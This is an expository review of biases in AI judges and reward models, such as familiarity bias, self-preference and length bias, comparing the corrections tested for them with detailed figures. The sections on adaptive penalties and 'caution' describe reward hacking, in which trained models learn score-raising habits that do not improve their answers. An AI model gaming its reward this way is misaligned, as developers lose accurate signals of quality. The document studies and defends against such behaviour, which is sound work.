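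When a judge filters thousands of candidates before anyone reads them, human reviewers can't correct most of its false rejections because they never see them. A related problem affected the AI-written checking programs in *VerifierBench*. The model that wrote them had tested half of the 16 faulty programs only on the kind of solution they allowed, so the tests couldn't reveal the fault.

Judges may also change what researchers attempt. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) argues that if AI reviewers can't tell strong work from weak work, they reward papers that take little effort and suit the reviewers, whoever wrote them. Ambitious work could then become less common even if no reviewer marked it down for being new.

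### Reasonable doubt and bias

A judge may have a good reason to doubt surprising claims, which is that most of them are false. In the screening example, half of the familiar findings are correct but only a fifth of the unfamiliar ones are. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a finding is correct once the judge has accepted it:

odds after = odds before × (acceptance rate for truths / acceptance rate for falsehoods)

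| | Odds before | Rate for truths / rate for falsehoods | Odds after | Chance that an accepted finding is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 to 1 | 0.95 / 0.30 = 3.2 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| Unfamiliar | 1 to 4 | 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

So even though the judge is stricter with unfamiliar findings, the ones it accepts are less likely to be correct than the familiar ones it accepts. If it were far too strict with unfamiliar findings, you would expect the few it accepted to be unusually reliable. This comparison isn't conclusive, because it averages over easy and borderline cases, and only the borderline ones show where the judge sets its standard. But it gives no reason to think the judge is too strict.

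The 15-point gap in accepting true findings could come entirely from a justified prior belief about how often familiar and unfamiliar findings are correct. A judge that accepts anything more likely to be true than false needs only evidence that slightly favors truth to accept a familiar finding, but evidence that favors truth by more than 4 to 1 to accept an unfamiliar one. Some true findings won't have evidence that strong, so the judge will reject more unfamiliar truths than familiar ones. This still counts as familiarity bias, even though the judge weighs all the evidence fairly.

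The doubt is unjustified if it affects the answer to a question it has no bearing on. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked whether conclusions followed from their premises, so it was irrelevant whether the conclusions were believable. Doubt also should not matter much when the judge can fully check the evidence. For example, simple arithmetic confirms a counterexample to Euler's conjecture, however unlikely it seemed.

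A judge's prior in favor of the majority answer can also be too strong. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three AI agents split two to one on 686 questions, and the outvoted agent was right on 175 of them (25.5%). A judge would be right to favor the majority in these cases, but it should still consider the minority answer.

Repeated checks also risk counting the same doubt more than once. Before the first round, the odds that an unfamiliar finding is correct are 1 to 4. Among findings that pass, the odds are 2 to 1. An independent second judge should start from 2 to 1. If it starts from 1 to 4 again, it will require eight times as much evidence as it should. A judge that isn't told about the first round could easily make this mistake.

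Even a justified prior reflects only how likely a finding is to be true, not how much it would matter. The invented judge rejects 76 unfamiliar findings in the first round, and 72 of them are false. Recovering the other four would take 19 rechecks for each true finding. That may not be worth the effort for routine results, but it would be if one of the four overturned a textbook claim.

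## Which corrections have been tested

Rechecking rejected work is expensive, so a judge that rejects correct work less often would be better. Researchers have tried changing the judge, adjusting its scores, and changing how another model writes the answers, but mostly to remove stylistic biases. One study counted how often judges rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording. None of the studies tested a correction on new results that experts had confirmed.

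### Showing the judge its own mistakes

In 2024, Ohi and colleagues tried to reduce the preference for predictable wording by showing the judge texts that it had scored unfairly. They chose the texts in three steps:

1. Put the log-likelihoods of the training texts on a scale from −1 to 1, with an average of 0. Do the same for how much the judge overrated each text compared with people.
2. Add the two numbers for each text and ignore the sign of the total.
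3. Put the eight texts with the highest totals in the prompt, along with their human scores.

The total is high if the judge overrated a predictable text or underrated an unpredictable one. These are the results:

| Task | Judge | BiasScore before | BiasScore after | Correlation with human scores, before | Correlation with human scores, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
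| | Llama2-13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar correction | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| | Llama2-13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The "before" prompts also contained eight examples, chosen at random, so the correction didn't make the prompt longer. But it does require texts that people have already scored. Neither the two drops for data-to-text nor the two for grammar correction reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the data-to-text drops came close. The texts contained no new claims.

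### Training a judge on unfamiliar solutions

*Rectify Evaluation Preference* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured false rejection directly. Three small models (Qwen2-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) answered the same math problems. The researchers kept sets of three solutions, one from each model, that reached the same final answer, which was correct in half of the sets. Each model then judged all the solutions, and was more likely to call a solution wrong the higher its perplexity to that model.

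The researchers then trained the judges with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts. They gave extra weight to verdicts that went against the bias:

- If the judge calls a solution correct, weight = perplexity / average perplexity.
- If the judge calls a solution wrong, weight = average perplexity / perplexity.

For example, if the average perplexity is 2, accepting a solution with a perplexity of 4 counts double. The weight applies to both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for an incorrect one. The training also gave correct and incorrect solutions equal influence overall.

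The table shows how many correct solutions by each model two of the judges rejected:

| Judge | Training | Qwen's solutions | Llama's solutions | Mistral's solutions | Accuracy on all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 6.3% | 17.1% | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| | Ordinary | 34.6% | 39.0% | 54.9% | 74.8% |
| | Weighted | 24.8% | 27.6% | 34.0% | 79.8% |
| Llama | None | 26.3% | 27.0% | 52.4% | 64.1% |
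| | Ordinary | 40.3% | 39.7% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| | Weighted | 27.3% | 26.7% | 37.5% | 77.9% |

Weighted training clearly improved the Llama judge. It reduced the judge's false rejections of Mistral's solutions by 15 points and barely changed the other two rates. The judge also accepted fewer wrong solutions. For the Qwen judge, the gap in false rejections between Mistral's solutions and its own shrank from 24 points to 9, but only because it rejected many more of its own correct solutions.

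Unfamiliar wording can't explain the whole gap. After weighted training, the Mistral judge rejected 47.9% of its own correct solutions but 38.4% of Qwen's, so Mistral's solutions may have been harder to follow. "Unfamiliar" here means written in another model's style, not using a new method. The correction requires access to the judge's weights and a set of solutions already marked right or wrong (5,760 in this case).

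### Warnings and second looks

A developer who can't retrain a judge can still try to reduce its bias through prompting. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven biases. One prompt described the bias before the judge compared two answers. In another setup, the judge gave a verdict, checked it for signs of the bias and then decided again.

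The second look improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The paper also calls the improvement from warnings consistent, but its detailed results show gains in 13 combinations and losses in 7. Warnings about formatting made all three judges slightly worse.

Warnings helped most when a wrong answer came with made-up citations and the correct one had none. Claude's accuracy in these cases rose from 78.8% to 90.6% with a warning, and to 84.4% when it instead reviewed its verdict. In those reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as fake but still reported no bias in its verdict.

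In this test, as in the tests of confident wording and formatting, the more impressive-looking answer was always wrong. A judge that distrusted every citation would get a perfect score, so the test can't show whether the warning makes judges reject correct answers with real citations. Similarly, a warning not to penalize unfamiliar claims might make judges accept more unfamiliar claims that are false.

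Yin and colleagues didn't test a preference for familiar claims. Their closest test was the bandwagon test, in which the prompt suggested that most people favored one answer. A second look raised Gemma's accuracy on that test from 90.2% to 96.2%.

How well a correction works also depends on whether the developer can name the bias. A second look for length bias raised Claude's accuracy on the length test by 4.6 points, but a second look for "any systematic bias" raised it by only 0.8. Similarly, a separate model trained to detect four of the biases reduced accuracy in five of nine tests on the other three. A second look also requires extra calls to the judge, while a warning adds only a few words to the prompt.

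### Reducing self-preference

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning about self-preference on a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three models from other families decided which summary was better. The warning corrected none of the cases in which Llama wrongly chose its own summary.

The researchers then tried steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations while it judges. They calculated these numbers in two ways, by averaging the difference between biased and unbiased choices and by optimization. They also tried training the judge on examples of better choices. The table shows how many of Llama's original choices each method reversed, with the authors of the summaries hidden during steering:

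| Method | Wrongly chose its own summary | Rightly chose its own summary | Rightly chose the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by optimization | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Training on preferences | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A good correction would reverse only the choices in the first column. Suppose that in 100 cases Llama wrongly chooses its own summary 30 times, rightly chooses its own 40 times and rightly chooses the other summary 30 times, so it is right 70 times. Steering by average difference lowers this to about 57, because it reverses more good choices than bad ones. Training raises it to about 78, even though it corrects only half as many bad choices.

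Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these won overall. The researchers tested this on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored nearly equally. They measured how much more often a judge chose its own answer than it chose another model's answer in similar pairs.

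Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% across four judges, but it fell by 69.9% for one, LongCat-Flash-Chat. The average drop for the other three was only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

Breaking up the comparison takes more compute per verdict and may not help unfamiliar work. If GPT-5 and Gemini both underrate unfamiliar answers, an unfamiliar answer they rate equal to a familiar one is actually better, and this test would not detect the bias.

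### Panels and statistical adjustments

Using judges from different model families limits self-preference, because usually no more than one of them wrote the answer. But it doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. If three judges mark an unfamiliar answer down by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 points, its average score is still 0.5 points lower. Hossain and colleagues found that three frontier judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones, which suggests that judges share many errors.

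*Beyond Consensus* (2025) addresses one error that judges share, the tendency to accept invalid outputs. It uses outputs of known correctness to estimate how each judge treats each model's work, then corrects for this with a regression. Self-preference is simpler to correct. If a judge adds 0.25 points to its own answers' scores, as in the earlier invented example, a developer can subtract 0.25.

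*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead adjusts the judge's confidence within groups of comparisons, such as those where one answer is much longer. For example, if a judge is 80% confident when it prefers the longer answer but is right in only 65% of those cases, its confidence should be lowered to 65%. The method covers position, length and model family.

A developer could treat unfamiliar answers as another group and estimate an adjustment for them. Applying the adjustment would take almost no work, but estimating it requires enough unfamiliar answers whose correctness is known, and these are hard to find. Old discoveries won't work because the judge has probably learned them, and an adjustment based on exam answers may not suit research.

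### Reading novelty ratings from hidden states

Schopf and Färber found that judges avoid very high and very low novelty ratings. In August 2026, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tried to correct this on the same set of machine learning ideas:

1. The model compares an idea with related papers, using written descriptions of the five ratings but no numbers.
2. When it finishes reasoning, a small classifier predicts the rating from the model's hidden state, the numbers that the network has computed internally.
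3. The researchers add the description of that rating to the model's text, and the model continues from there to write a justification.

The average F1 score for nine open models was about 22.3 out of 100. This was only about 4 points higher than the best alternative for each model, an improvement the paper reports as 22.3% (the matching numbers are a coincidence). Gemma 3 27B scored highest, at 25.2. Among six commercial models that rated the ideas in the ordinary way, the best was Claude Opus 4.5, at 17.1.

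Random guessing would do nearly as well. Suppose a judge assigns ratings at random, using each one as often as the reviewers did. If the reviewers gave 31% of ideas a 3, then 31% of the judge's 3s are correct and it finds 31% of the ideas the reviewers rated 3, so its F1 for that rating is 31. The five ratings' percentages add up to 100, so its average F1 is 20. The classifier also averaged 20.0 when it used the hidden state at the start of the reasoning.

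The method makes judges use more of the scale. Gemma 3 27B had an F1 of 25.4 for the most original ideas, compared with 0 for GPT-5.4. But the overall scores are weak evidence that judges can tell which ideas deserve the highest rating. Training the classifier takes little compute, but it requires human ratings and access to the model's hidden state, which rules out most commercial judges.

### Adjusting rewards for length and layout

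Two corrections for reward models remove the effect of length or layout. The simpler one subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character in the answer. Shinoda and colleagues introduced the other in April 2026. It finds neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words copied from the question, and sets those neurons to their usual values. This changes less than 2% of the network and requires no retraining.

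These are the results for FsfairX, the reward model with the strong length bias:

| Correction | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Length bias (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.14% | 77.93% | 17.21 | 86.68% |
| Length penalty | 93.45% | 85.12% | 8.33 | 89.67% |
| Neuron adjustment | 95.25% | 78.02% | 17.23 | 86.80% |

The neuron adjustment did no harm and reversed FsfairX's narrow preference for the false answer about autumn leaves, but it left the length bias unchanged. The length penalty halved that bias and improved overall accuracy by 3 points.

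The researchers then used each version of FsfairX to train Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained models' answers with its own. A length-controlled win rate can correct such a comparison by estimating how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

| Correction to FsfairX | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Length penalty | 46.9% | 44.0% |
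| Neuron adjustment | 51.2% | 39.5% |

The length penalty scores worst on the ordinary win rate and best on the length-controlled win rate. Length control adjusts the overall result but leaves the judge unchanged, so it doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. It could also remove credit that a longer answer deserved for being more complete.

A length penalty can hurt an unfamiliar claim that needs a long explanation. A 1,500-character explanation loses 1.4 points more than a 100-character answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference turns even odds into about 4 to 1 against the explanation.

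### Subtracting predictability from the reward

The formula from Zhang and colleagues, reward = q + α × log p₀, suggests correcting the reward by subtracting α × log p₀, which leaves only the quality q. For example, the two Mercury answers can be scored with α = 0.57 applied to the average log-likelihood per token, assuming the true answer has a quality of 1.0 and the false one 0.7.

| Answer | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Typicality term | Reward | Reward after subtracting the term |
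|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The day lasts longer" (true) | 1.0 | −1.15 | −0.66 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| "The year lasts longer" (false) | 0.7 | −0.46 | −0.26 | 0.44 | 0.7 |

The correction reverses the ranking, giving the true answer a higher reward than the false one. But this works only if the formula is accurate. Gibberish with an average log-likelihood of −8 would gain 4.56 points, so an original reward of −3 would become 1.56, the highest of the three. The correction could also remove credit for clarity.

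Zhang and colleagues didn't test this subtraction, but *RLPR* (2025) uses a similar one. Its reward for a chain of reasoning is how probable the reasoning makes the reference answer, minus how probable that answer was without the reasoning. This stops familiar reference answers from earning high rewards just because they are easy to predict. But it subtracts the same amount from every attempt at a question, so it can't move an unusual line of reasoning ahead of a familiar one.

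*CDE* (2025) favors unusual reasoning. It gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, then adds a bonus that rises as the answer becomes less predictable. The bonus is capped and can't turn a negative reward into a positive one, which protects against rewarding gibberish. For example, if the bonus is −0.2 times the average log-likelihood, a correct answer with an average of −0.5 earns 1.1, and a less predictable correct answer with an average of −2 earns 1.4.

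The method therefore depends on checking correctness reliably. If a biased judge wrongly rejects the more unusual answer, that answer's reward is −0.6 instead of 1.4. The bonus reduces the penalty but doesn't correct the judge's mistake.

### Penalties that adapt during training

When a model trains on a reward model's scores, it may learn reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the answer. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, described a system that looks for this during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 answers with their rewards and can add one penalty for a bad habit that seems to earn high scores. A second model checks every answer for these habits:

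reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Penalizing these habits raised average quality late in training from 3.39 to 3.84 on a 6-point scale for counseling and from 56.0 to 60.8 out of 100 for stories.

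The model that wrote the penalties also judged the final quality, which could have inflated the results. Two other judges confirmed the improvement in counseling, but the researchers report no such check for stories. The system also needs a judge to read every training answer.

Retraining the reward model with about 15,000 added pairs of answers that showed the habits didn't solve the problem, because the next model trained on its scores developed mostly different habits. A correction for one kind of familiarity might also be temporary if the model being trained can get the same reward another way.

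These penalties could encourage variety because they target phrases and structures that the model overuses. But they could also discourage a useful new method if the model began using it in many answers and the penalty writer mistook it for a trick. One counseling penalty targeted hedged disclaimers before an observation, and a similar rule in research could punish justified caution.

### Asking for several answers at once

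Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt for the model that writes the answers. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. They argue that a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, and that asking for several with probabilities brings the output closer to the variety in the base model.

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and improved human ratings by 25.7%, with no loss of factual accuracy. When asked directly to name a US state, the model answered California 95% of the time. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities came close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. The method needs no training and takes fewer calls to produce the same number of answers,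 but quality falls if the user asks for too many at once.

The US states example also shows that matching the training text restores ideas the model already had, but an idea that was rare in that text may remain rare. The method also doesn't change the judge. If a judge accepts 80% of unfamiliar true claims, doubling the number of such claims doubles the number that pass. But if the judge picks only one of five answers and prefers typical ones, the extra variety may make no difference.

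### When guarding against reward hacking penalizes novelty

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it has learned from, so one defense against reward hacking is to distrust unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a method they call "caution". They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they use the error as a penalty:

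cautious reward = reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers had Llama 3.2 3B write 512 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. The table shows how often that answer was correct:

| Questions | Reward only | Reward with caution | Caution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder math (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
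| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The small network learned only from answers to grade-school math questions. But on both harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error worked best. This shows that a reward model can fail badly outside its training data. Computing the penalty takes about as much work as computing the reward.

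Some of the improvement seems to come from familiar formatting. In one example, a long wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first of 1,000 by reward but 996th with caution. In another, a short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

Accuracy can't show whether caution penalizes unusual correct answers, because it stays the same when the method rejects an unusual correct answer for a conventional one that is also correct. In research, the unusual answer may be the only correct one. Suppose it has a reward of 1.4 and a prediction error of 1.5, while a familiar wrong answer has a reward of 1.0 and an error of 0.5. With λ = 0.8, subtracting λ times the error gives cautious rewards of 0.2 and 0.6, so the method picks the wrong answer.

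Caution lowers the reward for unusual answers because the reward model may overrate them, while the typicality correction raises it because the reward model may underrate them. Either adjustment could be right for a particular answer. Yu and colleagues themselves criticize an earlier defense for rejecting better answers that were only slightly unusual, and they suggest that the same prediction error could be used to encourage new behavior.

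The conflict is easier to resolve when answers can be checked for correctness. A developer can then check each answer first, as *CDE* does, and keep the bonus for unusual reasoning from outweighing the result. Without such a check, a developer could send answers with large prediction errors to a person or a stronger judge instead of lowering their reward. Yu and colleagues didn't test this, and it would be practical only if few answers needed a second review.

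### Comparison of the corrections

| Correction | What it changes | Main result | Main cost or requirement | What the test used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of biased scores (Ohi and colleagues) | Judge's prompt | BiasScore fell from 0.38 to 0.32 and from 0.17 to 0.02 on data-to-text | Human scores | Wording |
| Training weighted by perplexity (Tian and colleagues) | Judge's weights | Llama's false rejection of Mistral's solutions fell from 52.4% to 37.5% | Labeled solutions and training | Correct solutions in unfamiliar wording |
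| Warning or second look (Yin and colleagues) | Judge's prompt | Warnings helped in 13 of 21 combinations, second looks in 20 | Extra calls for second looks | Style and social cues |
| Steering (Barzdukas and colleagues) | Judge's activations | Reversed 97% of wrong self-preferences but also many right choices | Access to the model's activations | The judge's own summaries |
| Separate criteria (Yang and colleagues) | Judge's prompt | Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average | Longer judgments | Answers with similar scores |
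| Hidden-state ratings (Schopf and colleagues) | Judge's rating | Average F1 of about 22, compared with 20 for guessing | Human ratings and an open model | Ideas rated for novelty, not correctness |
| Length penalty (tested by Shinoda and colleagues) | Reward | Length bias fell from 17 to 8 points | Can penalize necessary explanation | Length |
| Neuron adjustment (Shinoda and colleagues) | Reward model's activations | Length bias stayed at 17 points | Access to the reward model | Length and layout |
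| Adaptive penalties (Baldo and colleagues) | Reward during training | Counseling quality rose from 3.39 to 3.84 out of 6 | A judge for every training answer | Overused habits |
| Caution (Yu and colleagues) | Reward | Accuracy on grade-school math rose from 71.5% to 81.1% | May reject unusual correct answers | Standard questions with known answers |
| Verbalized sampling (Zhang and colleagues) | Prompt for the writing model | Creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied | Leaves the judge unchanged | Mainly variety |
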